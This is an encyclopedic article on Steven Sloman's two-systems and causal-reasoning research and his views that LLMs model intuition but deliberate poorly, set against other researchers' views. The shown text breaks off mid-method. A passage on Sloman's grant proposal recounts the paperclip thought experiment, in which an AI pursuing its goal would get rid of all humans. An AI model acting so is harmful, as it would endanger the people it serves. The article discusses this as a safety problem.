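# Steven Sloman on causal reasoning and understanding in large language models

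## Sloman's research on how people reason about causes

Steven Sloman is a cognitive scientist at Brown University who studies how people reason, make decisions and form beliefs. He received his doctorate in psychology from Stanford in 1990 and, according to his Brown University biography, *Steven Sloman*, began teaching at Brown in 1992 after postdoctoral research at the University of Michigan. He later edited the journal *Cognition*. Early in his career he trained with David Rumelhart, one of the developers of backpropagation. This method trains a neural network by working backwards from the error in its output to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusting the connections to reduce the error. Today's large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, are trained the same way.

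Sloman has talked about LLMs in interviews since late 2023. His comments draw on much older work: a theory that people reason with two systems, experiments on how people think about causes, and research on why people believe they understand things they cannot explain.

### Two systems of reasoning

Philosophers and psychologists have distinguished quick thinking from careful thinking for centuries. Sloman's *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (1996) gathered the properties that many of these distinctions share and argued for two systems that compute in different ways. The associative system relies on similarity and closeness in time, so its answer to a question depends on what the question resembles and what has usually accompanied it. The rule-based system uses symbols with logical content and variables. A rule such as "if X is a mammal, X has lungs" applies even to an animal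 the reasoner has never heard of, because X can stand for anything.

In Sloman's theory, as Gigerenzer and Regier (1996) summarize it in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, the associative system picks up the environment's statistical structure, while the rule-based system captures its logical, hierarchical and "causal-mechanical" structure. So as early as 1996, Sloman treated working out how a mechanism operates as rule-based reasoning.

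In conversation he uses the plainer words "intuition" and "deliberation", and he separates them by what the thinker notices. In Faithful Politics' *Why We Think the Way We Do with Cognitive Scientist Steven Sloman*, a podcast interview, he says that people asked for Napoleon's last name, or for five plus seven, produce the answer without noticing how they reached it. Most people can also add 36 and 25, but they go through steps and know that they are doing so. He adds that modern AI resembles the intuitive kind of thinking. Awareness separated the two kinds less strictly in his 1996 theory, which Gigerenzer and Regier read as allowing rule-based processing to be unconscious too.

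Sloman's main evidence for two systems was that a person can hold two contradictory answers at the same time. He pointed to cases where an old answer persists after a better argument supports a new one, which one would not expect if people had a single reasoning process. The best known is the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then judged whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

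Some 80% to 90% of participants choose the feminist bank teller. By the laws of probability that cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller:

P(teller and feminist) ≤ P(teller)

If five of every hundred women who fit the description work as bank tellers, then at most five of them are feminist bank tellers. Participants generally accept this once an experimenter explains it, but their first answer still seems right to them. Sloman explains this by arguing that the associative system answers by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller. In his 1996 paper, he argues that the rule-based system can suppress the associative system but cannot completely inhibit it. His explanation depends on the first answer coming from similarity, which Gigerenzer and Regier dispute, arguing that the wording of the problem is ambiguous.

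### Seeing and doing

Around 2000, Sloman began to focus on causes, work that led to his book *Causal Models* (2005). A causal model represents which things cause which others. One can draw it as a set of arrows and use it to predict what an action would do. The idea that people run small models of the world in their heads goes back decades. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), causal Bayes nets, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out in 2000, then gave causal models a precise mathematical form.

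Pearl's mathematics is based on the difference between observing something and making it happen. P(Y|X) is the probability of Y given that one has *seen* X, while P(Y|do(X)) is the probability of Y given that someone has *set* X from outside, which researchers call an intervention. To calculate P(Y|do(X)), one deletes every arrow that points into X, keeps the other arrows, and works out the probability of Y in the remaining graph. One deletes those arrows because X no longer depends on its usual causes, so its value carries no information about them.

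A barometer shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Suppose that low air pressure has a probability of 0.3, that it always makes the barometer fall, and that the barometer otherwise never falls. Storms follow low pressure with probability 0.8 and other weather with probability 0.1. Someone who sees the barometer fall can be certain that the pressure is low, so

P(storm | barometer falls) = 0.8

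Now suppose that someone forces the needle down by hand. The needle's position now depends on the hand, and the pressure keeps the probability it had before:

P(storm | do(barometer falls)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

Holding the needle up also gives a storm probability of 0.31, whereas *seeing* a steady barometer lowers it to 0.1. The barometer therefore predicts storms very well but does not affect them. By contrast, if someone could force the air pressure down, the probability of a storm would be 0.8, the same as when one observes low pressure, because there is no arrow into pressure to delete.

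Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, tested whether people delete the arrow when they reason. The participants were 238 undergraduates at the University of Texas. Some of them read that A causes B, A causes C, B causes D, C causes D, and that D definitely occurred. They then answered whether, if B had not occurred, D would still have occurred, and whether A would have occurred.

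Under Pearl's analysis, the answer to both questions is yes. D occurred, so B or C must have occurred, and only A could have produced either of them, so A occurred too. Supposing that B had not occurred means cutting the arrow from A to B. This doesn't change A, so A still produces C, and C is enough to produce D. Of the students who read this version, 80% said D would still have occurred and 79% said A would have.

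The other students read the same argument with the causal language removed (if A then B, if A then C, and so on). Ordinary logic supports the opposite conclusion about A here, because "if A then B" and "B is false" together imply that A is false. Only 36% of these students said that A would still hold, and 57% said that D would. The same 238 students also answered a concrete version, in which a prism splits a beam of light in two and either half is strong enough to activate a robot.

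The gap may exist simply because a causal story leads readers to take A's occurrence more for granted. Sloman and Lagnado therefore ran a second experiment, with Brown undergraduates, that stated outright that the initial cause had occurred. The wording "if D did not occur" also leaves open the possibility that D didn't occur because its cause didn't, so a third experiment asked about someone preventing D. The percentages here are the shares of participants who said that the cause of the missing event would still have been present.

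| Version | Causal wording | If-then wording |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, 238 students | 79% | 36% |
| Robot, same students | 71% | 55% |
| Letters, initial cause stated | 74% | 50% |
| Robot, initial cause stated | 55% | 45% |
| Letters, event prevented from outside | 80% | 67% |
| Robot, event prevented from outside | 75% | 67% |

The later rows come from groups of about twenty students, so their figures are less reliable. In the second experiment, the difference between causal and if-then wording appeared for the letters but not for the robot. Explicit prevention raised the figures, but not by a statistically significant amount. It also raised them for the if-then arguments. Sloman and Lagnado took this to mean that people read "if" causally when the scene is plainly physical.

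In their last and cleaner experiment, they told 78 Brown undergraduates that every rocketship has components A and B and that A causes B to operate. Asked to suppose that B was not operating, 68% said that A would still operate. When asked to suppose that something had *prevented* B from operating, 89% did. Almost nobody (2.6% and 5.3%) thought that B would run without A, so the students were not treating the components as unconnected. Most people without training in Pearl's mathematics seem to reason roughly as it prescribes, at least in this case, though a sizeable minority did not follow the principle. The evidence covers only that one principle in very simple systems where causes never fail, and people make well-documented errors when two independent causes share one effect.

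Intervening also helps people learn what causes what. In Lagnado and Sloman's *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (2004), participants either watched probabilistic data from a causal chain or produced the data by setting variables themselves. They then chose the causal model most likely to have generated the data. Those who intervened chose correctly more often, and two follow-up experiments ruled out the explanation that intervening had given them better information.

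### The knowledge illusion

The students in these experiments received the causal model, and people do much worse when they have to supply it themselves. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists then at Yale, showed this in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the same effect, describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated themselves again.

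The ratings fell after people tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding more for causal mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for the plots of films, or for procedures such as cooking pasta, so ordinary overconfidence may explain only part of the drop. They called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. Sloman and his former student Philip Fernbach call it the knowledge illusion, which is also the title of their 2017 book.

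In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, including Sloman, applied the procedure used with zippers to political policies. They recruited 198 US residents online and asked them about six policies, including a national flat tax, a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions and a single-payer health system. After each person explained how two of the policies would work, average self-rated understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a 7-point scale.

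The researchers also expected people to become more moderate. They measured extremity as the distance from the midpoint of a for-or-against scale, from 0 to 3. Among the 87 people who stated a position both before and after explaining, extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. Some of them may have felt obliged to back down after a poor explanation, so another 111 people gave their position only afterwards, and their extremity averaged 1.19. In a second experiment, some participants listed reasons for their position instead of explaining the mechanism, and their positions did not change. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people can base reasons on values or hearsay and need very little knowledge to give them, while trying to explain a mechanism makes the gaps in their knowledge hard to miss.

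The illusion of understanding seems to hold up, but the hope that exposing it would calm political argument does not. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the later experiments with larger samples (306, 405 and 343 people) and registered their plans in advance. Participants again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but their positions were as extreme as before. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an atlas of replications, also lists a second failed replication, by Walker and colleagues in 2023.

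Sloman and Fernbach use the idea of a community of knowledge to explain why people misjudge their own understanding. In their account, most of what a person relies on when thinking is held by other people, and individuals do not keep careful track of where their own knowledge stops. In the Faithful Politics interview, Sloman gives the example of the iPhone, which took thousands of people to invent and depended on chips that physicists and computer scientists had been developing for decades. A smaller example is that he relies on his wife to know what they need from the supermarket. Some of this sharing happens between people who pursue a goal together, but much of it comes from strangers, many of them long dead, who worked out things like counting and the number zero. Sloman thinks deliberation depends on such strangers too, because people mostly deliberate using arithmetic, language, logic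 and other systems learned from their culture.

The falling ratings do not show whether this explanation is correct, since people might also overrate their understanding of zippers simply from having used so many. But the community of knowledge does explain how humans came to have plumbing even though most people cannot describe how a flush toilet works.

Sloman says in the same interview that his work on causes led him to the illusion. He had taken cars, airplanes and iPhones as evidence that people reason about causes with great sophistication, and he was "sort of amazed" by how poorly the participants in his experiments understood causal systems. Both observations can be true because they concern different tasks. Most of the students could reason correctly about a causal model described in a few lines of text, but people who felt sure that they understood a zipper could not produce the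 model themselves. Any comparison between human and machine causal reasoning therefore depends on which task is used and whether the human is allowed to ask somebody else.

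## What Sloman has said about large language models

Sloman has talked about LLMs mostly in interviews about his books, where AI takes up a few minutes. His answers are short and informal, but they changed little between late 2023 and the end of 2025.

### The interviews

In *Living in a Vacuum of Ignorance*, an interview for the Brown Political Review from around the end of 2023, Ariella Reynolds asked Sloman whether generative AI concerned him as "a kind of hive" that distils what various communities know. He replied that people have always turned to other people for answers without knowing how other people work. A politician who asks for money often wants power but will give some other reason, and people sometimes don't know what motivates them. AI can make things up too, but he thinks it is at least as understandable as a human being, and we can probe a machine in ways that we cannot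 probe a person. For instance, a researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times or alter its internal activity halfway through an answer.

This comparison concerns how well anyone can see inside an adviser and leaves open whether the advice is good. Sloman also worried about the unforeseen consequences of a technology that changes almost everything people do, as television had. Among kinds of fake news, he worried most about deepfakes, because they replace sensory experience with something that isn't real. But he sounded more excited than alarmed. He told Reynolds that generative AI had given him a bigger insight than anything else into how the mind works, the question he had pursued for decades, though he added that it was "not the full story".

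The part missing from LLMs is deliberation, which Sloman discussed on the Artificiality Institute's podcast. One method that bears on the subject is Meta's System 2 Attention. "System 2" is a common name for slow, careful thinking, and "attention" is the part of an LLM that determines how much each piece of the input affects the next piece of output. Ordinary attention gives some weight to irrelevant material. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds that they think it's Sydney, the model becomes more likely to answer Sydney. In System 2 Attention, which Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar introduced in 2023, the model first rewrites the user's text without the opinions and irrelevant details, then answers from the rewritten text. This probably wouldn't count as deliberation in Sloman's sense, since the designers chose the two steps and the model carries out both by predicting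 text as usual.

At the end of 2024, Sloman talked about connectionism, the approach that models the mind as a network of simple connected units, in Computing Up's *Collecting Cognition with Steve Sloman*. He described what LLMs capture in more detail in spring 2025, telling Faithful Politics that modern AI "blows me away" and can be thought of as a sophisticated intuitive process. It draws on far more data than human intuition does, but he thinks the two are qualitatively very similar because both depend on memory and can fill in a pattern from a small part of it. He said AI was "not so good" at deliberation, though developers were working on it.

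In the same conversation, he estimated that people are unaware of 98% of their mental activity. The figure is obviously rough, but it may explain how AI could give him his biggest insight into the mind even though it leaves out deliberation. If most of the mind works unconsciously, a machine that reproduces intuition captures much of what the mind does.

Sloman's fullest statement is in *Why Security Leaders Struggle With Security Culture*, a December 2025 interview on the SecureTalk podcast. The host, Justin Beals, credited Sloman's new book, *The Cost of Conviction*, with the point that LLMs work by association, which is only part of human cognition. Sloman agreed. He called LLMs "great models of intuition" and said they are much more intuitive than humans because they hold so much more information and have more power to combine it. He said that in deliberation they are "nowhere near what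 humans can do".

He again explained the difference with sums, contrasting 7 + 5 with 362 + 471. To answer the second, most people add the units to get 3, add the tens to get 13, carry the 1, and add the hundreds to get 8, which makes 833. Sloman calls their awareness of these steps the "key cue" that they are deliberating.

Sloman says people can do this because they can eventually learn any formal system someone teaches them. His examples are arithmetic, computer languages, natural language, moral theories and "mechanistic understandings of how toasters work".

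Elsewhere in the interview, Sloman mentioned an old estimate by the cognitive scientist Thomas Landauer, based on data from memory experiments, that a human brain holds about one gigabyte of symbolic information. Sloman said this could be off by a factor of ten. For comparison, an LLM with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Parameters aren't symbolic information, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference gives some idea of why he expects machines to beat people at association.

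Beals introduced the episode by saying that LLMs "cannot yet deliberate". Sloman was more careful, saying that "LLMs may get there", but that AI researchers have been trying to turn deliberation into an algorithm "forever" and have not yet captured it the way LLMs have captured intuition.

### The argument in steps

Sloman doesn't set out a formal argument in these interviews, but his remarks fit together roughly as follows:

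1. People think in two ways. Intuition retrieves or completes patterns from memory, and deliberation goes through steps that the thinker is aware of.
2. LLMs learn associations from huge amounts of data and answer by completing patterns.
3. Human intuition works in a similar way but with much less information, so LLMs are good models of intuition and in some respects exceed it.
4. People can also learn formal systems from their culture and apply them step by step.
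5. LLMs cannot yet do this nearly as well as people can.
6. LLMs therefore capture one part of human thinking much better than the other.

Sloman argues partly from history that LLMs resemble human intuition. He told SecureTalk that psychology labs did much of the early work behind LLMs, including Rumelhart's work on backpropagation, so it isn't surprising that LLMs mirror basic properties of human beings. This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because the theories of the mind that the designers borrowed from could be wrong, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether brains learn by anything like backpropagation.

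Sloman's claim that LLMs cannot yet deliberate nearly as well as people is likely to draw the most disagreement. He offers it as an observation about current systems, so it can go out of date. He gives no reason why a network that learns from text could never deliberate, and it would be odd if he did, since the human brain is also a network and can deliberate. Models that write out long reasoning before answering had been on sale for more than a year when he spoke to SecureTalk, but he didn't discuss them.

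### Awareness of the process

One can easily check whether a person is aware of how they added two numbers by asking them. This is much harder with an LLM, because even if it prints the units, the tens and the hundreds before it prints 833, those steps might have had no effect on the answer. If "aware" means consciously experiencing the steps, nobody knows how to check for that in a machine.

One could drop consciousness from the test and check only whether the answer depends on the steps, which an outsider can observe. An experimenter could change the model's written total for the tens from 13 to 12 and let it continue. If the model is using its written work, it should then answer 823. If it still answers 833, either something else produced the answer or the model noticed the error, and the experimenter would have to find out which. Sloman hasn't proposed this version, and he might say that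 it leaves out what he cares about.

Human reports aren't perfect either, as his example of the politician shows. People can presumably report how they carried a 1 when adding numbers more reliably than they can report why they want power.

Sloman says that if people think with a formal system for long enough, it becomes intuitive too, which also makes his view harder to test. A bookkeeper might see that 362 and 471 make 833 without noticing any steps, so a correct answer doesn't by itself show whether someone deliberated. An LLM has learned from far more worked examples than any bookkeeper, so when it solves a problem, a defender of Sloman's view can always reply that it used very good intuition. Testing the view would require problems that differ enough from anything in the training data, or some way to look at how the model reached its answer.

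### What this implies about causes

Sloman does not say outright in these comparisons that LLMs cannot reason about causes. He comes closest when he lists the toaster among the things that people learn to deliberate with. His 1996 theory also assigned causal mechanisms to the rule-based system. These two points suggest that he would expect LLMs to be worse at working out what an unfamiliar mechanism will do than at recalling facts about a familiar one, though he has not said so.

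Suppose someone unplugs a toaster while the bread is still down. In many toasters, an electromagnet holds the lever down against a spring. A person who knows this can reason that the magnet will let go without electricity and the spring will push the bread up. An LLM might give the same answer because it follows the same chain of causes, or because many people have written online about toasters that pop up when the power fails, and we couldn't tell which from the answer alone. A question about an invented machine could make it easier to tell, because the model would have to use a description it had never seen before. Psychologists have started to compare models and people directly on causal problems. *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) does this with more than 20 LLMs.

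The toaster is a slightly awkward example for Sloman, given his work on the knowledge illusion, because most people who own a toaster could not explain how it works. He claims that people *can* learn such things when taught, so he is comparing what humans can learn with what LLMs do now. It would be fairer to give the model the same lesson, for example by describing the mechanism in the prompt, and then ask people and the model the same questions.

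### Shared intentionality

In *The Knowledge Illusion* (2017), Sloman and Fernbach argue that machines do not share intentionality with people. This older argument doesn't depend on deliberation. In the interview with Faithful Politics, Sloman said that two people share intentionality when they have a common goal and work towards it cooperatively, as a couple does when building a family. They remember, perceive and decide things together along the way. Scientists disagree about which other animals can do this. Sloman thinks it's pretty clear that insects can't, and he described chimpanzees and dogs as open cases, with some researchers rating dogs above chimpanzees.

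The 2017 book predates current chatbots, so any application of it to LLMs is an inference. The natural inference is that an LLM is more like the strangers in Sloman's community of knowledge than like a collaborator. It gives a person access to what many strangers worked out, but it has no stake in whether the person's project succeeds. But chatbots often behave like collaborators. They keep track of what the user wants, ask questions when a request is unclear and change their plans when the user objects. Whether they share the user's goal or only produce the text that someone with that goal would produce seems about as hard to settle as the question about dogs.

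Shared intentionality is also separate from causal reasoning, because a machine could predict the effects of its actions perfectly and still have no interest in what people want.

### Teaching AI sacred values

Sloman addressed this last possibility in a grant proposal that he described to SecureTalk. The proposal concerned the paperclip problem, a well-known thought experiment in which people tell an AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI might conclude that the best way is to get rid of all humans, who use resources that could go into paperclips.

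His proposal used a distinction from *The Cost of Conviction*. People sometimes decide by comparing the outcomes their options would lead to. At other times they apply what Sloman calls sacred values, rules about which actions are right or wrong whatever the outcome, such as the rule against murder. They tend to hold these rules absolutely, and Sloman says that no amount of money would get him to murder someone. According to a summary of his February 2026 appearance on *Stay Human*, the Artificiality Institute's podcast, attitudes to AI have come to resemble sacred values, with some people certain that it will save the world and others certain that it is fundamentally evil.

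Sloman proposed to teach the AI sacred values first. He thought it might make better decisions about consequences once it had internalized those values, partly because they would match the user's. The funder rejected the proposal "out of hand", and Sloman says he doesn't know why.

Beals raised the problem that people disagree about which sacred values to put first. Sloman agreed and said the situation is worse than that, because communities sometimes shape their values to be as different as possible from a rival community's. This seems like a serious difficulty for the proposal, but less so for a rule as widely held as the one against murder, which would be enough to rule out the AI's plan in the paperclip story.

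Sloman thinks people rely on sacred values partly because predicting consequences is so hard, "especially in a complex world with multiple causes operating all the time". The standard theory of deciding by consequences, expected utility theory, multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The probabilities have to be the right ones, however. A decision-maker needs to know how likely an outcome is if they *act*, which in Pearl's notation gives

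EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | do(action)) × U(outcome)

where U is the value of an outcome and the sum covers every outcome that could follow.

The barometer shows what goes wrong if one uses associations instead. Storms follow a steady barometer with probability 0.1, but they occur with probability 0.31 overall. Suppose that a storm costs a farmer $100 and that it costs $1 to hold the needle steady by hand. If the farmer goes by the association, the calculation is:

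- hold the needle: 0.1 × $100 + $1 = $11
- leave it alone: 0.31 × $100 = $31

Holding the barometer's needle has no effect on the weather, so the probability of a storm stays at 0.31 and the farmer should expect to lose $32 by holding it, even though it seems to save $20. More data about barometers and storms won't correct the mistake, because the association is real. The farmer needs a causal model, which shows what causes what. The work grows quickly with several causes, because ten causes that can each be present or absent allow 1,024 combinations.

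Sacred values greatly reduce the need to predict effects but don't eliminate it. An AI with a rule against killing still has to know which of its actions would kill someone, and unless the action is as direct as a gunshot, that means predicting its effects. The second stage of Sloman's proposal would need even more causal knowledge, since the AI would have to compare the consequences of all the options its rules allow. If LLMs are as poor at deliberation as he says, this stage would be the hardest for them.

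## Where other cognitive scientists agree and disagree with him

Sloman claims that LLMs reproduce human intuition well but so far deliberate poorly. The philosophers Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager take a similar view in *How LLMs Might Think* (2026), arguing that if LLMs think at all, they probably do it purely by association. Better-known researchers tend to dispute one of Sloman's two claims or put the gap between people and machines somewhere else.

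| Who | What LLMs do well | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Steven Sloman | Intuition, much as people have it | Deliberation, so far |
| Judea Pearl | Finding statistical associations | Causal knowledge, unless someone builds in causal assumptions |
| Alison Gopnik | Passing on what people already know | Finding new causes by acting on the world |
| Melanie Mitchell | Many tasks, by means unlike ours | World models that can deal with novelty |
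| Chandra Sripada | Both fast and slow thinking, much as people do | The ability to learn from as little data as a child |

### Pearl: what observation cannot settle

Pearl, whose mathematics Sloman uses in his own work on causation, thinks the problem lies in the data a model learns from. Tiehen's *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) explains Pearl's argument with church records from Murcia in Spain. Between 1600 and 1836, days within a month of the church's prayers for rain were 71% more likely to be wet than other days. The economists who studied the records think that drought, rather than prayer, explains the pattern. In their view, drought causes both the prayers and the rain, because people pray during long dry spells, which in Murcia tend to end in rain.

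Suppose that half of all days follow recent prayer, and that it rains on 17.1% of those days and 10% of the others. If prayer causes the rain, getting the church to pray gives a 17.1% chance of rain. If drought causes both, getting the church to pray leaves the chance at its overall average, 13.55%. Records of prayer and rain alone would look the same in either case, however many centuries they covered.

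Pearl describes a ladder with three rungs: associations at the bottom, then the effects of interventions, then counterfactuals, such as whether it would have rained last Tuesday if nobody had prayed. In 2022, Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved that facts about associations do not settle questions on the higher rungs. A learner therefore has to start with some causal assumptions, or in the slogan Pearl borrowed from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, "No causes in, no causes out". Pearl doesn't object to machines as such, since engineers could give them these assumptions. But standard deep learning models start without any, and Tiehen reports that Pearl includes LLMs among them.

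Pearl's claim is stronger than Sloman's because it would apply to a model of any size that learned only from associations. Sloman describes what current LLMs do and says they may improve.

The obvious reply is that the text LLMs learn from, unlike the church records, includes reports of what happened when people intervened, such as drug trials and repair manuals, and causal claims that people have already worked out. A model that learns from the economists' paper is given the causal links from drought to prayer and from drought to rain, so it doesn't have to infer them from rainfall. This reply is consistent with Pearl's mathematics, because the text supplies causal information, but it weakens the argument from the mathematics to LLMs. Tiehen acknowledges that some researchers, including Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, are more optimistic than Pearl. However, the same text also contains centuries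 of sincere claims that prayer works, and a model could repeat the economists' conclusion without being able to work out a similar case that nobody has written about.

### Gopnik: libraries and children

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, has used Pearl's framework to describe how children learn. In a 2025 article in *Science*, she, Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that large models are cultural and social technologies, like writing and print, that let people use information others have gathered. On this view, asking whether an LLM is intelligent makes little more sense than asking whether a library is.

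Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, describes AI's shortcomings through stories, including one about a golem and another about stone soup. In the stone soup folk tale, travellers promise to make soup from a stone, and the villagers provide all the real ingredients. In Gopnik's earlier version about AI, the public provides the text, the corrections and the carefully worded prompts.

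Her best evidence comes from children. In experiments she helped develop, a child gets a box that lights up when certain blocks touch it. Preschoolers can work out which blocks light the box, partly by trying them, though nobody has told them and they couldn't have read the answer. Sloman's own research supports her on this point. In his experiment with Lagnado, people who set variables themselves identified the causal model more often than those who watched.

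Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, found a related difference between adults and LLMs. They gave both the same unfamiliar material, which the models learned through fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a model's connections). People generalized well from the material, while the models largely failed to and were influenced more by their prior expectations. However, fine-tuning is only one way for a model to learn, and LLMs can often pick up a new pattern from a few examples in the prompt.

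Gopnik's view of LLMs as a cultural technology closely resembles Sloman and Fernbach's idea of a community of knowledge. In both accounts, people rely on what others have worked out, and an LLM is a new way to access it. But Sloman also treats the LLM as a model of an individual's intuition, which would be an odd way to describe a cultural technology such as a library.

Sloman and Gopnik also disagree about what LLMs lack. Sloman describes deliberation as dependent on formal systems that people learn from their culture, such as arithmetic. A four-year-old with a box and some blocks has learned very few of these. If Gopnik is right, an LLM could master every formal system that people have written down and still be worse than a preschooler at discovering something new about the world.

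### Mitchell: right answers by other means

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, worries that people read too much into test scores. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, give the example of BERT, an early language model. It did nearly as well as people on a test that asked which of two statements was consistent with an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer. When they changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than guessing.

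Mitchell and Krakauer contrast such shortcuts with human concepts, which they describe as mental models that include causal knowledge. People use these models to generalize from little data, imagine alternatives and test hypotheses by intervening. But Mitchell and Krakauer leave open the possibility that enough correlations could amount to a new, nonhuman kind of understanding. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

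Mitchell's view has changed little since. In March 2026, she told Benjamin Riley in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* that dealing with novelty takes something like a world model, or a collection of them, and that analogy is part of this. She doesn't think LLMs have that capacity yet. In August, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she called AI an "alien intelligence" and recommended testing it with methods that psychologists use on babies and animals. One of her cautionary examples is a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioners.

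In *LLMs as models for analogical reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) found that models matched people on analogies in several conditions but responded differently to some variations of the task. One would expect this if models and people sometimes reach the same answer in different ways.

Mitchell and Sloman roughly agree about what LLMs lack. Both also give society much of the credit for human intelligence. Mitchell told Riley that our generality comes more from our "social embedding" than from individual minds. They disagree about how well LLMs model human intuition. Sloman calls them great models of it, but if Mitchell is right, they may resemble it only in the answers they give.

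### Sripada: cognitive cousins

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, thinks LLMs resemble people in their slow thinking too. He calls them a "cognitive cousin" of humans and explained why on Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape in August 2026.

Sripada distinguishes two kinds of processing in an LLM. In-weight processing uses what training has stored in the model's connections, such as the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. He matches this to intuition, as Sloman would. In-context processing uses the prompt to determine what to do. Given "Albert Einstein is German, Mahatma Gandhi is Indian, Marie Curie is", the model has to infer that the next word should be a nationality, when it might otherwise have continued with "a scientist". Sripada thinks this ability, together with chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes out), gives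 LLMs something much like deliberation.

Sripada's lab tested this with a version of the Stroop task, in which people have to override a habit to follow a rule. It used a small model that had only learned to predict text. Given "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is", the model tends to continue with "red". The researchers then added a rule that swapped red and blue, which conflicted with this habit. Sripada says the model showed several effects known from human experiments. For instance, a long, taxing rule hurt performance only where it conflicted with the habit. He described the experiment before publishing it and gave no figures.

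Carroll offered a counterexample. When someone who lives 500 feet from a car wash and wants their car washed asks whether to walk or drive, LLMs say to walk. Sripada admitted he had been about to say the same thing. This is also a good example for Sloman, since the wrong answer comes from the usual association between short distances and walking.

Sripada concedes that LLMs learn much less efficiently than people. He estimates that a child needs perhaps 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to become fluent, while an LLM needs 100 to 300 billion, at least a thousand times as many. But he argues that two minds can end up alike even if one needs far more experience than the other.

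The best-documented evidence for convergence comes from Sloman's own university. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave LLMs a task that people had already done. The learner sees small sets of shapes and must work out what an invented word such as "wudsy" means, with feedback after each set. The word could mean "blue or small, but not both", or "the same colour as another object in the set". The task covered 112 rules, each with about 75 shapes and answers from about 22 people.

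In the last quarter of the shapes, GPT-4 labelled 98.7% correctly for the 34 rules that needed only "and", "or" and "not", while people averaged 93.2%. For the other 78 rules, which compare objects or refer to all or some of them, GPT-4 labelled 73.7% correctly and people 79.2%. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to state its rule, its labels fitted that rule about 96% of the time. But it never correctly stated one of the harder rules, and usually combined features of the shapes it had seen.

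The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller model, Gemma, on people's answers. On new lists of shapes, its predictions accounted for 84.8% of the variation in what people said, more than the best earlier model built from explicit logical rules. A version trained on the correct answers instead gave more correct answers but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation, so the first model had learned something about how people go wrong. The first model fit people's answers just as well on 20 rules left out of its fine-tuning, but it generalized poorly to rules about majorities and minorities, which involved new concepts.

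These results are a problem for the view that LLMs only do intuition, since inferring a logical rule seems a clear case of what Sloman calls rule-based reasoning. One of the researchers, Roman Feiman, said in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* that the study "really changed my mind" about whether neural networks could reason logically. The models' failures fit Sloman's theory better. Gemma never learned the rule "the same colour as another object", though people did. That rule requires a variable, because the other object could be anything, and Sloman made variables a mark of the rule-based system in 1996. But both models are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about today's models.

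Jacob Russin, a Brown researcher who did not work on the study, gave the Herald another reason for caution. LLMs learn to predict human language, so they may behave like people because they have learned to imitate them. Some evidence also suggests that neither rules nor networks alone best explain people's behavior. The models in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) combined the two and predicted people's answers on the same task better than 21 purely rule-based models did.

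Sripada looks for the pattern of strengths and errors that slow thinking produces in people. Even if all of Sripada's parallels hold up, Sloman could still deny that LLMs deliberate, because he looks for awareness of the steps, which a Stroop task doesn't measure.

### Can associations yield a causal model?

Pearl's argument concerns what a learner could work out from associations alone, but researchers can also look inside an LLM for signs of causal knowledge. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, another study led from Brown, using sentences about four kinds of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable. People's sense of what is possible depends partly on what they think causes what, so a model that separates these categories may have picked up some of the same causal knowledge.

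The researchers recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each sentence as a long list of numbers, *r*. They subtracted the list for one category from the list for another and averaged the differences over many pairs:

v = average of (r₁ − r₂)

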